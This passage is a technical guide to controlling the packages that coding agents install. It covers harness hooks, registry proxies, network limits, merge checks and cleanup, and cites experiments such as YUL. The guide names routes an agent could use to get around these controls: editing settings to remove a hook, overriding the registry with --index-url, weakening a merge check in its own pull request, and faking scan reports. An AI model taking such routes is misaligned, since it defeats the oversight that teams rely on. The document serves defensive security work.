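2. The harness compares the type of request with the hook's matcher, a pattern that selects the requests the hook should receive.
3. If they match, the harness sends the hook the details of the request.
4. The hook checks the request and either blocks it or raises no objection.
5. If the hook blocks it, the harness does not carry it out. The model receives the hook's explanation in place of the usual result.
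6. The model can try again, and the hook checks the new request too.

Suppose an agent wants to install requests 2.30.0, which has three known vulnerabilities. The part of the input that matters to the hook is short:

```json
{
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": {"command": "pip install requests==2.30.0"}
}
```

The hook looks up the version and replies:

```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
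    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "requests 2.30.0 has 3 known vulnerabilities. Use 2.33.0."
  }
}
```

The explanation for a blocked install should help the agent proceed, for example by naming a permitted version or an approved replacement, or by describing how to file a request. If the agent sees only "blocked", it has to guess what to try next.

File edits take more work to check. An edit request may contain only the lines that change, so the hook has to apply the edit to a copy of the manifest and read the result. It should also compare the new manifest with the old one, so that existing dependencies don't block an unrelated edit.

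### Hooks in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot

The names of the hooks differ, as do the requests they cover.

| Harness | Before a shell command | Before a file edit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `PreToolUse`, matching `Bash` | `PreToolUse`, matching `Edit` and `Write` |
| Codex CLI | `PreToolUse`, matching `Bash` | `PreToolUse`, matching `apply_patch` |
| Cursor | `beforeShellExecution` | Not covered by that hook |
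| OpenCode | A plugin | A plugin |

Agents add packages both by running commands and by writing files, so a team needs to cover both. An agent may also have other tools that do either. Claude Code, for example, can use PowerShell or an external file-editing tool, and each needs its own entry in the hook's matcher.

Teams should check carefully what happens when the hook itself fails. In Claude Code, exit code 2 blocks the request. Exit code 1, the usual sign of failure on Unix systems, does not, and neither does a crash, a timeout or a missing script. One mistyped path could therefore disable the whole check while the agent carries on. Anthropic added an `onFailure` setting in version 2.1.295 that blocks the request in all these cases:

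```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [
      {
        "matcher": "Bash|PowerShell|Edit|Write",
        "hooks": [
          {
            "type": "command",
            "command": "python3 /opt/acme/check_packages.py",
            "timeout": 30,
            "onFailure": "block"
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

With this setting, a registry outage can stop the agent from working if the script times out waiting for a response. To limit the disruption, the script should first check whether the request involves a package and allow all other requests without a lookup.

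An organisation's managed settings are a better place for a package check than the project's settings. Claude Code normally picks up changes to its settings files during a session, so an agent that can edit the project's settings could presumably remove a hook defined there. Users can't turn off hooks in managed settings from their own settings files. Cloud sessions don't read the personal settings on a developer's laptop, so a hook installed only there won't run in them.

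A hook can still refuse a request when the user has turned off permission prompts. This is because `PreToolUse` hooks run before Claude Code checks its permission mode, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained*.

A hook can also protect the lockfile. An example in Anthropic's hooks guide blocks direct edits to `package-lock.json` and tells the model why. npm can still update the file when an install command runs.

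Codex hooks work much like Claude Code's. Codex accepts the same reply from a hook and also treats exit code 2 as a block, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Hooks* (2026). Vaughan's *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable* (2026) reports that version 0.124 extended hooks from shell commands to file edits and other tools. OpenAI requires someone to review and trust a hook before it runs, unless it is a managed hook, so an automated setup needs a test that the hook is active. Both harnesses start all matching hooks at the same time, so one check can't depend on another having finished.

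The online guide Agentic Software Engineering shows a `beforeShellExecution` hook for Cursor, and Madatha lists the same one. It is less clear whether Copilot in VS Code can enforce a hook. Madatha's table from June 2026 lists no enforcement for it, but the table also lists none for Codex, which already had stable hooks by then, so it may be wrong about Copilot too. A team that uses Copilot should test its version by trying to install a harmless package that the hook ought to refuse.

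### A hook with seven checks

Bagmar and Saraf wrote a hook of about 400 lines for Claude Code. It examines each `pip install` command before it runs and makes seven checks:

- whether the name closely resembles that of a popular package
- whether the package exists on PyPI
- whether its first release is less than 30 days old
- whether it comes from an untrusted source
- whether any requirements file in the command contains other sources or pinned versions
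- whether the command changes pip's configuration file
- whether OSV lists a vulnerability in the pinned version

The hook caught 10 of the 11 attack scenarios it targets. In the one it missed, the package was real and had no obvious fault, but the project didn't need it. All nine pairs of model and harness refused that package without help. But the models missed the vulnerable versions that the hook caught, which is a good argument for using both.

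Bagmar and Saraf tested the hook on the scenarios they had built it to catch, so its result of 10 out of 11 is weak evidence of how it would handle new attacks. They describe the hook as a feasibility demonstration. It reads only the install command, so it doesn't check commands such as `uv sync` that install packages without naming them. They recommend that a production version check the full list of packages the resolver selects.

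The hook also mistakenly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages (0.5%). Each has a name one character away from another package's, as `tomli` is from `toml`. An approved list would remove these false alarms. The 0.5% rate covers only the name and source checks, and it could be higher for less popular packages.

A team would need to change two details of the design before using it. The hook recommends the lowest version that fixes a vulnerability. For requests 2.30.0, it could recommend 2.31.0, which is also vulnerable, so the agent might need several attempts to find an acceptable version. The hook also ignores vulnerabilities that have no fix, although the rule for new findings would send those to the security team.

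### How YUL works

YUL, which Sharma and colleagues at KTH in Stockholm published in November 2026, checks something different. Where Bagmar and Saraf's hook accepts an old version that has no known vulnerability, YUL requires the latest release. It also reads manifests as well as install commands. It works in six steps:

1. A developer gives the agent a task, and the agent decides to add a library to a manifest.
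2. YUL intercepts the edit before it reaches the disk and extracts the dependencies.
3. It looks up the latest stable release of each package in the registry.
4. If a version is stale or a package does not exist, YUL blocks the edit and explains how to fix it.
5. The agent tries again with the correction.
6. Once every dependency passes, YUL allows the edit.

In Sharma and colleagues' example, an agent writes a `requirements.txt` with three faults. It pins NumPy to 1.26.4, limits pandas to versions below 3, and includes `numpyfast`, which does not exist. YUL returns instructions to use NumPy 2.5.4, change the pandas range to `>=3.0.6,<4.0.0`, and replace `numpyfast` with a real package. It would have accepted `pandas>=2`, because that range includes the latest release.

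YUL checks the version in an install command if there is one. It allows a command with no version, because the package manager will fetch the latest release. An invented package name in such a command would presumably reach the registry.

YUL is a single program that supports seven kinds of manifest. In Claude Code, it blocks an edit by exiting with code 2. In OpenCode, a plugin runs the same program and raises an error to stop the edit.

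### How often agents wrote stale versions

Sharma and colleagues tested YUL with 60 tasks, ten for each of six ecosystems. They based each task on one of the ecosystem's ten most downloaded packages, but the prompts never mentioned a package or manifest. Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran in OpenCode. Each agent attempted every task three times with YUL and three times without, for 720 runs in all.

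The table leaves out runs in which the agent never declared the expected package, usually because it wrote the feature itself.

| Ecosystem | Opus, stale without YUL | DeepSeek, stale without YUL | Opus, corrected by YUL | DeepSeek, corrected by YUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 29 | 27 of 29 |
| Maven | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 5 of 6 | 22 of 22 |
| Cargo | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
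| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 | None needed | None needed |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 | None needed | None needed |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) | 39 of 42 (93%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

The correction figures come from the separate runs with YUL, which also happened to include 42 stale runs out of 144 and 54 out of 148. YUL therefore corrected the agents' mistakes without improving their first attempts.

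GitHub Actions accounts for much of the overall stale rate. Excluding it lowers the rate from 29% to 10% for Opus and from 39% to 22% for DeepSeek. GitHub Actions has no install command that looks up a version, so both models wrote version numbers from memory and got them wrong every time.

The difference between the models is largest in Maven. Opus looked up versions on Maven Central in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek did so in 14 of 30. DeepSeek mostly checked the version of the Spring Boot framework and wrote the others from memory. Looking up a version didn't always help. DeepSeek twice used a search service whose index was out of date. In another run it found that the latest release of a MySQL connector was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

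In the other four ecosystems, the agents usually added packages with commands such as `go get` and `npm install`, which fetch the latest release. A few Python runs used an open-ended version range instead. In the stale Cargo runs, the agent typed a version instead of using `cargo add`. A written rule to use the install command is therefore probably one of the more useful instructions a team can add, although it doesn't help with GitHub Actions. The npm evidence is weak, since Opus declared the expected package in only three of the ten tasks.

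YUL's benefit may be larger than the table shows, because the table counts only the expected package in each task. In one DeepSeek run, YUL corrected four GitHub actions, which the table counts as one correction. But a correction means only that the run ended with the latest version, not that the finished project worked with it.

### Old versions that agents chose on purpose

Some of the stale versions were sensible choices. Both agents used version 0.24 of a set of Go tools because later releases needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. In a task for Java 7, they usually chose Kotlin 1.5.32 or 1.6.21, since newer releases would not have been compatible. DeepSeek found a compatible version by trying progressively older releases until one built.

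YUL counts all of these as stale. A strict rule could lead the agent to choose a version that doesn't work or to upgrade the project's whole toolchain to satisfy the check. One of the three Opus runs that YUL failed to correct involved this kind of compatibility constraint.

A team can avoid this by giving the hook the version its policy selects, rather than simply the latest release. The approved range for Acme's project would exclude any Kotlin release that can't target Java 7, so the hook would never suggest one. If no permitted version works, the agent should ask for an exception and include the build error as evidence.

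### When the model distrusts the correction

In 9 of the 30 GitHub Actions runs with YUL and in 2 Maven runs, DeepSeek wrote that YUL's message might be a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in text the agent reads. YUL was recommending releases too recent to be in DeepSeek's training data, and DeepSeek wrote that one version number "doesn't sound real".

In most of these runs, DeepSeek eventually accepted the correction, sometimes after comparing it with the official release tags. It kept the old version in two runs, its only failures to correct a stale version.

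Opus never voiced this suspicion. The harness may be part of the reason. Claude Code labels the message as coming from a hook, and its built-in instructions tell the model to treat such feedback as if the user had written it. OpenCode returned YUL's text as an ordinary error from the file-writing tool, with no indication of its source. The two agents differed in both model and harness, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

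DeepSeek's caution is reasonable in general, because an agent should be suspicious of unexpected instructions in a tool's output. A team can describe the package check to the model in the system prompt, but it shouldn't try to remove this caution with a broad rule such as "trust all error messages". Each message can also include a way to verify the version, such as the registry command that lists the package's releases, so that the agent can confirm the correction from an independent source.

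### What a hook cannot read

A hook can check only the dependency declarations it can parse. In two of the Opus runs that YUL failed to correct, the stale versions were in a less common part of a Cargo manifest that YUL did not read. YUL's developers can fix a gap like that because Cargo's format has a fixed number of ways to declare a dependency. They can't do the same for a Python `setup.py` file, which is a program and can build its list of dependencies in any way the language allows. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend `pyproject.toml`, which lists dependencies as plain data.

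Shell commands raise the same problem because a command may run a script that installs packages, and the hook receives only the script's name. Anthropic says Claude Code's filter for matching command patterns is best-effort, and advises teams to use the permission system when they need a firm rule. A hook could refuse any command whose effects it can't determine, but that would block a lot of ordinary work.

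A hook can check transitive dependencies by first running the resolver in a mode that installs nothing, but this slows each request and can exceed the hook's time limit. An agent can also keep retrying after a refusal, so the team needs a limit on attempts.

For these reasons, a hook needs a second control outside the harness, such as a registry proxy or a merge check. Another option is an operating-system sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can use. Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, tested a sandbox whose restrictions last the whole session and apply to every program the agent starts. Such a sandbox can stop a script from contacting an address the team has blocked, without analyzing the script's code.

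## Controls at the registry, the network and the merge

A script or an unfamiliar install command can bypass a hook. Controls outside the harness act on the download or on the proposed code change, so they work the same way whether the model follows its instructions, misinterprets them or follows an attacker's instead.

Bagmar and Saraf prepared npm and Cargo projects that pointed to an untrusted registry, which served altered copies of two popular packages, `express` and `serde`. The copies ran data-stealing code during installation. Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed them without comment. Claude Opus refused only when the registry was at an external web address. When the registry ran on the agent's own machine, Opus installed the package and raised the problem after the code had run. If the machine could have reached only the company's own registry, the external download would have failed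 for all three models.

### How a registry proxy handles a request

A package manager usually requests the list of a package's releases, then the file for the release it selects. A registry proxy responds to both requests.

Suppose an agent runs `pip install parceltools` on 20 March, with the same releases and seven-day wait as in the earlier example.

1. **Name.** pip asks for the list of releases. The proxy normalises the name, checks the forbidden list, and removes 5.0.0 because it is outside the approved range.
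2. **Source.** The proxy takes `parceltools` from PyPI. It takes Acme's own names, such as `acme-billing`, only from the private registry, so it never considers an outsider's copy.
3. **Age.** It removes 4.3.1, which is four days old.
4. **Advisories.** It removes 4.3.0, which has a serious flaw.
5. **Licence.** It finds that the remaining releases, 4.1.0 and 4.2.0, have an MIT licence, and keeps them.
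6. **Download.** pip picks 4.2.0 from the shortened list. The proxy fetches the file, compares its hash with the one PyPI publishes, saves a copy, logs the request and serves the file.

pip then finds that `parceltools` needs `labelparser`, and the proxy repeats the process for that package.

Hiding a blocked release from the proxy's version list works better than only refusing the download. If 5.0.0 had been on the list, pip would have chosen it, and the install would have failed when the proxy refused the file. But hiding a release can cause the same misleading "not found" error as npm's waiting period.

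A proxy can't enforce Acme's whole policy, because the policy treats direct and indirect dependencies differently and a proxy can't distinguish them. A request for `six` looks the same whether the agent added it directly or `python-dateutil` depends on it. The proxy can apply the forbidden list and the automatic criteria to every package, while a hook or merge check applies the approved list to direct dependencies.

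The proxy also can't distinguish a new vulnerability from an inherited one. If it hid every version with an advisory, a new advisory for requests 2.30.0 would break the next clean install of every project locked to that version. One solution is to give the proxy two addresses, a strict one for adding packages and a more lenient one for installing from an existing lockfile. A simpler solution is to block only known malware at the proxy and leave other advisories to the merge check.

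A proxy that saved the malicious LiteLLM versions before PyPI quarantined them could have kept serving them afterward. A proxy should therefore recheck its saved packages against malware records at least daily.

### Choosing a product

Harness' *AI Coding Security Risks Demand Dependency Firewalls* (2026) describes a commercial registry proxy with rules for severity, age and licence, plus custom rules. The company says the proxy blocks, flags or passes each package version and never saves blocked ones. The article reports no tests of these claims.

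Harness contrasts its product with scanners, which report a vulnerable package after it is in the codebase. Checking packages earlier is an advantage, but the severity rule depends on published records, as scanners do, so the age rule is more useful against new malware. In one of Harness' examples, packages less than 30 days old only trigger a warning and can still be installed, so a team should set this rule to block them.

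Several cloud services also offer proxies. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), a paper on how institutions admit outside software, names Google Artifact Registry, which can cache public packages and combine them with private ones behind one address, and Azure Artifacts, which lets the owner of a package feed control which public versions enter it. In October 2025, GitLab had a similar service for Maven in beta, with caching and a configurable order of sources. A team would need to check separately whether any of these can apply age and licence rules.

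Open-source options include devpi for Python and Verdaccio for npm. Both can cache public packages and host private ones, but a team will probably have to add many of the policy rules itself or through plugins.

Some products sold for the same purpose work inside the agent's tools instead. OX Security's *Malicious Dependency Blocking* describes an early-access feature that checks npm and pip packages when an agent installs them or edits a manifest. The feature blocks the whole operation if any package is known to be malicious. It works more like a hook than a proxy, and it may miss installs that don't go through a supported tool. Its activity log covers only seven days, which is too short to trace a package identified as malware a month later.

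### Closing the route around the proxy

An agent can override the registry address in pip's settings with `--index-url`. The network therefore has to block direct connections to public registries.

Filtering by IP address alone doesn't work well. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which presents a tool for supervising coding agents, points out that a package download and an upload of stolen data both look like an encrypted connection to some address on port 443. The tool permits connections only to the agent's own machine and to a network proxy, a server that forwards general web traffic. The proxy can read the full URL, method and body of each request before allowing or blocking it.

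A team can use this detail to allow downloads from its registry but refuse uploads, which would stop malware on the agent's machine from using a stolen token to publish an infected package. Bagmar and Saraf's local registry could still have served its package, since connections within the machine are allowed, but the malicious code would have had much more trouble sending the data out.

### Why allowing PyPI does not approve a package

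Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent, has a firewall and a recommended list of permitted addresses, both on by default. The list includes the public registries for JavaScript, Python, Java and other languages.

This list allows whole sources rather than individual packages. Almost anyone can publish on PyPI, so allowing its address also allows `pycrypto`, the malicious LiteLLM versions, and a package that an attacker registered under a name a model invented. The firewall still makes it harder for malicious code to send data to an attacker's server, and GitHub presents it mainly as a defence against such leaks.

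To restrict packages, a team can turn off the recommended list and add only the address of its registry proxy. A full URL is safer than a domain because `https://packages.acme.example/agents/` covers only that path and everything below it, while `packages.acme.example` covers the whole site and its subdomains. Turning off the list also blocks operating-system packages and container images, so the team may have to provide those through its own servers.

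An organisation can enforce these settings centrally. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains that administrators can add an internal registry for all repositories and stop repositories from adding their own addresses. The default leaves these settings to each repository. GitLab introduced similar central lists for its agents in version 19.0.

Copilot's firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool. It doesn't cover external tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), or the setup steps that prepare the machine before the agent starts. Many projects install their dependencies during setup, so the file that defines the setup steps needs its own review, and its install commands should use the registry proxy too. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall.

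### Routing requests to a mirror or snapshot

The AI company Reflection describes a stricter arrangement in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It trained its Beam model partly on coding tasks in disposable sandboxes, where agents needed to install packages. Unrestricted access could have let them overload outside services or find ways to cheat on a task.

Each sandbox has a component that inspects the sandbox's traffic and passes on only what the policy permits. The policy can also redirect registry requests to an internal copy of the registry (a mirror) or to a selected snapshot of the registry from an earlier time. Permitted traffic goes to a shared service with the sandbox's identity attached, and the service caches responses and logs each sandbox's requests. These controls are separate from the software that isolates the sandbox, so the company could use two kinds of isolation with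 the same network rules.

For a product team, a week-old snapshot of the registry would work as a waiting period that the agent can't override with a flag. It also wouldn't contain an invented package name that someone registered yesterday. But it would lack recent security fixes, and it could still contain malware that the public registry has since removed. The team would need to update the snapshot regularly and delete known malware from it.

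To inspect encrypted requests, the company also had to install its own certificate in each sandbox and configure common package managers to accept it. Programs with their own list of trusted certificates needed extra setup, and programs that accept only one specific certificate did not work. The report is good evidence that this design is practical at scale. It is not good evidence that the design makes agents' package choices safer, because it gives no figures on how many unwanted packages the policy stopped, and the sandboxes were for training and evaluation, not for building products.

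### Separating installation from execution

Installing a package requires the network, while running most tests does not. A team can therefore download packages on a machine that can reach only the registry proxy, then install and test them in a sandbox with no network access. In Python, the commands could be:

```bash
# Download: access to the registry proxy only
pip download --only-binary :all: --require-hashes \
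  -r requirements.txt -d packages/

# Install and test: no network access
pip install --no-index --find-links packages/ -r requirements.txt
python -m pytest
```

The hash option works only if `requirements.txt` lists every package with its hash, including transitive dependencies. For npm, `npm ci --ignore-scripts` installs the packages in the lockfile without running any install scripts. If an approved package needs its script, `npm rebuild <package>` can run it later inside the sandbox. Scripts that download another file will fail there unless the team supplies that file in advance.

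Neither stage should have credentials it doesn't need. The download stage may need a token for the registry proxy, but that token should be read-only. A developer's cloud keys and publishing tokens should stay outside both environments. Reflection's sandboxes don't need registry credentials to fetch their extra container images, because the host machine supplies the images.

Malicious code may still run when the tests import the package. Without network access or keys, it can't easily steal much, but it can change the project's files, and those changes may reach the pull request.

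### Comparing the code before and after

A merge check compares the manifest and lockfile in the pull request with those in the main branch and screens only the differences. It can apply the approved list here because the manifest shows which dependencies are direct.

The comparison should cover sources and hashes as well as versions. Suppose a pull request claims only to add `python-dateutil` to Acme's project:

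| Difference in the lockfile | Result |
|---|---|
| `python-dateutil` added from PyPI | Allowed, because it is on the approved list |
| `six` added as its dependency | Allowed if it passes the automatic criteria |
| `requests` has the same version but a different hash | Held for a person to investigate |
| `acme-billing` now comes from PyPI | Blocked, with an alert to the security team |

A check that compared only names and versions would miss the last two rows. A hash can change for a legitimate reason, since maintainers can add files for other operating systems to an existing PyPI release, but nothing in this task explains the change.

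The check also needs protection from the change it examines. GitHub runs an ordinary pull-request workflow as it appears in the proposed change, so an agent could weaken the check in the same pull request that adds a bad package. Acme can require its security team's approval for the relevant files with a `CODEOWNERS` file:

```text
/.github/                @acme/security
/dependency-policy.yml   @acme/security
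/.claude/                @acme/security
/pip.conf                @acme/security
```

This file only triggers a review request unless the repository's rules also require approval from code owners. The list omits the manifest and lockfile so that the security team doesn't have to approve every routine update.

### GitHub's dependency review

GitHub's *dependency-review-action* (2022), now in its fifth major version, is a check that compares the dependencies before and after a pull request. It is available for public repositories, and for an organisation's private repositories with an Advanced Security licence. A failed check blocks the merge only if the repository's owner has made the check required.

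| Option | Default | Suggested setting for Acme |
|---|---|---|
| `fail-on-severity` | `low` | Keep the default |
| `fail-on-scopes` | `runtime` | `runtime, development, unknown` |
| `allow-licenses` | None | `MIT, BSD-3-Clause, Apache-2.0` |
| `deny-packages` | Empty | `pkg:pypi/pycrypto` |
| `warn-only` | `false` | Keep the default |
| `retry-on-snapshot-warnings` | `false` | `true` if another workflow submits the dependency data |

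The default for `fail-on-scopes` lets a pull request add a vulnerable development tool, even though that tool may run on a developer's machine.

If the action can't identify a licence, it reports this but doesn't fail. It also only warns about a Scorecard result below 3, which is about right for such an unreliable signal. It has an option to list forbidden packages but none to list approved ones or set a minimum age, so Acme needs its own script for both.

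GitHub recommends block lists because they are more practical than listing every acceptable dependency. A block list suits a team with no time to handle requests, but not one worried about invented package names. GitHub has deprecated its block list for licences, `deny-licenses`, and may remove it in the next major version, so new configurations should use `allow-licenses`.

GitHub's *Configuring the dependency review action* shows how to keep the action's settings in a separate repository. This is a good choice because an agent with access to only the project can't edit them. The workflow file that points to those settings still needs a code owner.

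### GitLab's approval policies

GitLab's equivalent requires extra approval. According to GitLab's *Merge request approval policies*, a rule can apply to new vulnerabilities, existing ones, or both, and can take into account whether a fix is available, whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, and its EPSS score. The feature requires Ultimate, GitLab's top subscription tier.

By default, GitLab requires approval if a scan is missing or a rule is invalid, so an agent can't avoid the policy by deleting the scan job. But GitLab doesn't verify that scan reports are authentic, so an agent that can edit the job could presumably produce an empty one. The team should define the scan in a central policy, not in a file that the agent can change.

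Some details of the policy can surprise a team:

- The settings that stop authors and committers from approving their own changes apply only when the policy finds a violation. Malware that nobody has reported produces no violation, so the team should also turn on these restrictions in the project's own settings.
- An approved licence exception covers later versions of the package with the same licence.
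- A licence exception for `pkg:gem/bundler` also covers `bundler-stats`, because GitLab matches the start of the name. Adding `@` to the end limits it to `bundler`.
- Service accounts and access tokens can have permission to bypass the policy. An agent's account should never be one of them.

The scan's coverage also depends on the project. In version 19.0, GitLab's scanner can resolve the full dependency tree for Maven, Gradle and Python projects with no lockfile. If that fails, it reads the manifest and finds only direct dependencies.

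The merge system can also have flaws. Vulners' *CVE-2026-6063* describes one in GitLab that let users with the developer role remove code-owner approval rules under certain conditions. GitLab fixed it in versions 18.9.7, 18.10.6 and 18.11.3. Organisations that run their own GitLab servers have to install such fixes themselves.

### Checks on GitHub's coding agents

GitHub also scans its coding agent's work for insecure code, leaked secrets and vulnerable new dependencies before anyone reviews it (*Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality*, 2025). It has extended these scans to agents such as Claude and Codex that work directly in GitHub repositories (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). The scans are on by default and need no Advanced Security licence.

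These checks are looser than Acme's rule for new findings. They cover only malware advisories and vulnerabilities rated high or critical, so they would not flag the `.netrc` flaw in requests, which has a score of 5.3. The agent then tries to fix any problems the checks find. Repository administrators can turn individual checks off, according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026). The checks are a useful first pass, but a team should still require dependency review before a merge.

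GitHub says the checks have prevented hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities, but doesn't report how many involved dependencies.

The limits on who can approve Copilot's work are stronger. Copilot can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge a pull request. GitHub also prevents the person who requested the pull request from approving it. By default, workflows don't run on the agent's code until someone with write access allows them, so a required dependency check stays pending until that happens. That person should look for changes to workflow files before allowing the run.

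An agent on a developer's laptop may have none of these limits, because it often uses the developer's own login. The team should give it a separate account that can open pull requests but can't approve them or change repository settings. The team should also require someone who didn't start the task to approve the agent's pull requests.

### What each layer adds

| Layer | What it can examine | What it misses | Main cost |
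|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | Commands and manifest edits before they take effect | Installs hidden in scripts; unsupported tools | Setup for each harness |
| Registry proxy | Every package requested through it, including transitive ones | Whether a package is direct; code already in the repository | A server or subscription; an outage stops new installs |
| Network restriction | Where the agent's programs connect | Bad packages from a permitted registry | Maintaining the permitted addresses |
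| Separated installation | Nothing by itself; it limits what package code can reach | Harmful changes to project files | More setup; some install scripts fail |
| Merge check | The full difference in the manifest and lockfile | Code that has already run on the agent's machine | Review time and, for some products, a licence |

A small team can start without a registry proxy:

- Set a seven-day wait in the package manager and disable install scripts.
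- Run the agent in a container without personal or production credentials.
- Commit a lockfile with hashes.
- Make dependency review a required check. For a private repository without the necessary licence, a script can run OSV-Scanner on both lockfiles and compare the results.
- Require a second person's approval, and a code owner's approval for policy and workflow files.

An agent can still override the package manager's settings and install a bad package before the merge check runs, but the container limits the damage.

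A large organisation should add a registry proxy and make it the only package source its agents can reach. It should separate installation from execution, keep the policy in a repository that agents can't edit, and give agents their own accounts. It should keep the proxy's logs for at least a year, since malware can go unnoticed for months.

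## Stopping an agent and reversing what it installed

A package check can fail because an agent typed an old version number or because malware has already run on its machine, so a team needs a range of responses. It also needs a procedure for undoing whatever the agent installed before the check failed.

### Four responses to a failed check

| Response | When to use it | What happens to the task |
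|---|---|---|
| Return a correction and allow a retry | The version is stale, vulnerable or deprecated, or the package has an approved replacement | The agent continues |
| Ask a person | Two retries have failed, no permitted version works, or the licence is unclear | The agent does other work or stops |
| End the session | The agent tries to get around a refusal | Someone reads the log before restarting the task |
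| Suspend the agent's credentials | Malicious code may have run, or the agent has used a token for something outside its task | The security team takes over |

An agent should be able to resolve most refusals by correcting its request. If the refusal message names a permitted version, one retry is often enough, and a second allows for a mistake such as updating only one of two manifests. There seems to be no published test of different limits, so two retries per dependency is a starting point. The script should count attempts per package, not per command, because an agent that fails with `pip install` may try `uv add` or edit the manifest by hand. The script should keep the count outside the project, where the agent can't reset it.

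If an agent repeats a refused request word for word, the script should immediately refer it to a person. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, reports that small models sometimes got stuck in a "stubbornness loop", retrying a forbidden command unchanged. Yan suggests telling the model in advance that it works under a policy, so that it doesn't mistake a refusal for a syntax error. The model in Yan's experiment had only about 26 million parameters, so larger models may get stuck less often.

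The response should depend on the kind of fault, not the number of faults. The default policy in Xie's VibeGuard, a scanner that checks a project before publication, allows up to five medium findings but also has rules that block certain faults regardless of the count. Package checks need such rules because one malicious package matters more than five medium flaws. Xie's tests don't show where to set the thresholds, since all three of the tool's policies made the same decisions on eight artificial projects.

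An agent that adds `--index-url` to its first install command may be copying a tutorial, and correcting it is enough. The session should end if the agent adds the option after a refusal, edits the hook's settings, or copies a refused package's source code into the project.

Ending the session requires stopping the whole container or virtual machine, because closing the harness can leave other programs running. In March 2026, an attacker published malicious releases of axios, a popular JavaScript library for making web requests. In *axios Compromised on npm*, Kurmi (2026) describes installing one on a monitored build machine. The malware detached itself from npm and contacted the attacker's server again 36 seconds after its first contact, during a later build step. Kurmi works for StepSecurity, which sells this kind of monitoring. Before deleting the stopped machine, the team should save a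 copy of its disk if possible, since the disk may show what ran.

Suspending credentials works only if the person on call has the authority to do it. In the axios compromise, the attacker controlled the lead maintainer's accounts on both npm and GitHub. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026), the first maintainer to respond had fewer permissions than the stolen account, so he couldn't revoke its access or stop the attacker from undoing his fixes. He had to contact npm. An agent's account should therefore never have administrator rights, and at least two people should be able to disable it.

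### When the advisory service is unreachable

A script must treat a failed lookup differently from a lookup that finds no advisories. If it treats a timeout as an empty result, every package will pass during an outage.

For a new package, the check can use a local copy of the advisory database if the copy is less than a day old. OSV-Scanner can work from a downloaded copy. Without a copy that recent, the check should hold the request and tell the agent that the service is unavailable, because an agent that receives only an error may conclude that the package is at fault and choose a worse one. The script should handle retries, at increasing intervals, and shouldn't count the failures against the agent's limit.

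Installing from the existing lockfile can continue, because the team has already screened those versions. A pull request that adds a dependency should wait, with its merge check pending. If it contains an urgent security fix, the security team can look up the package by hand and approve it. The waiting period still works during the outage as long as the registry can supply release dates.

### Why a revert is sometimes enough

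A vulnerable package does harm only if somebody exploits a flaw in it. If an agent installs requests 2.30.0 in a sandbox and a scan flags it ten minutes later, an attacker has had only ten minutes to exploit it, so replacing the package is almost certainly enough. If the same version has been running in production for months, the team should also search its logs for signs of an attack, especially if the flaw is on a list of exploited vulnerabilities.

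A malicious install script has already run by the time anyone reads the alert. Reverting the commit changes only the project's files, so it doesn't remove a program the script placed elsewhere on the machine or recover a stolen key. The team has to rebuild the machine and replace every credential the script could have read.

The cleanup required depends on whether any of the package's code ran. The malicious axios releases added a dependency, `plain-crypto-js`, whose install script fetched the malware. Because axios never imported that dependency, a machine with install scripts disabled would have downloaded the files without running them, and deleting the files would have been enough. A team should confirm from its configuration and logs that scripts were off before relying on this.

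### What to restore at each stage

The next table covers reversing the installation of a vulnerable or unwanted package. A malicious package also requires new credentials and a rebuilt machine, unless the check blocked it before any of its code ran.

| What to restore | Blocked before the write | Installed in a sandbox | Merged | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Nothing | Discard the edit | Correct the main code and open branches | Also correct every supported release branch |
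| Lockfile | Nothing | Discard the edit | Resolve again and rescan | The same for each release branch |
| Installed files | Nothing | Delete the sandbox | Reinstall on machines that pulled the change | Also reinstall on servers |
| Caches | Anything a trial resolution downloaded | Delete the sandbox's cache | Clear build caches and container layers | The same |
| Build outputs | None | Delete them | Rebuild | Rebuild, sign and publish |
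| Deployed versions | None | None | None, unless merges deploy automatically | Replace them and tell users to update |

A change that the hook blocked before the write can still require cleanup. If the hook ran pip's resolver to find transitive dependencies and pip built a package that turns out to be malicious, the team should treat that package as installed.

An installation is easiest to reverse when it happened in a disposable sandbox. The team deletes the sandbox and starts again from a fresh copy of the repository, because malicious code could have altered the sandbox's project folder. If the sandbox's only credential was a read-only token for the registry proxy, the team has only that token to replace.

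An unmerged pull request is harder to assess. Closing it keeps the package out of the main code, but opening it may have started an automated build that installed the package. Kurmi therefore advises teams to check the build machine as well.

After a merge, `git revert` undoes the agent's commit, including any code that uses the package. If the revert conflicts with later changes to the lockfile, it is safer to use the package manager to remove or replace the package, then commit the new lockfile. Running `npm ci` then replaces the installed packages. In Python, a new virtual environment is better than `pip uninstall`, which leaves the package's transitive dependencies in place.

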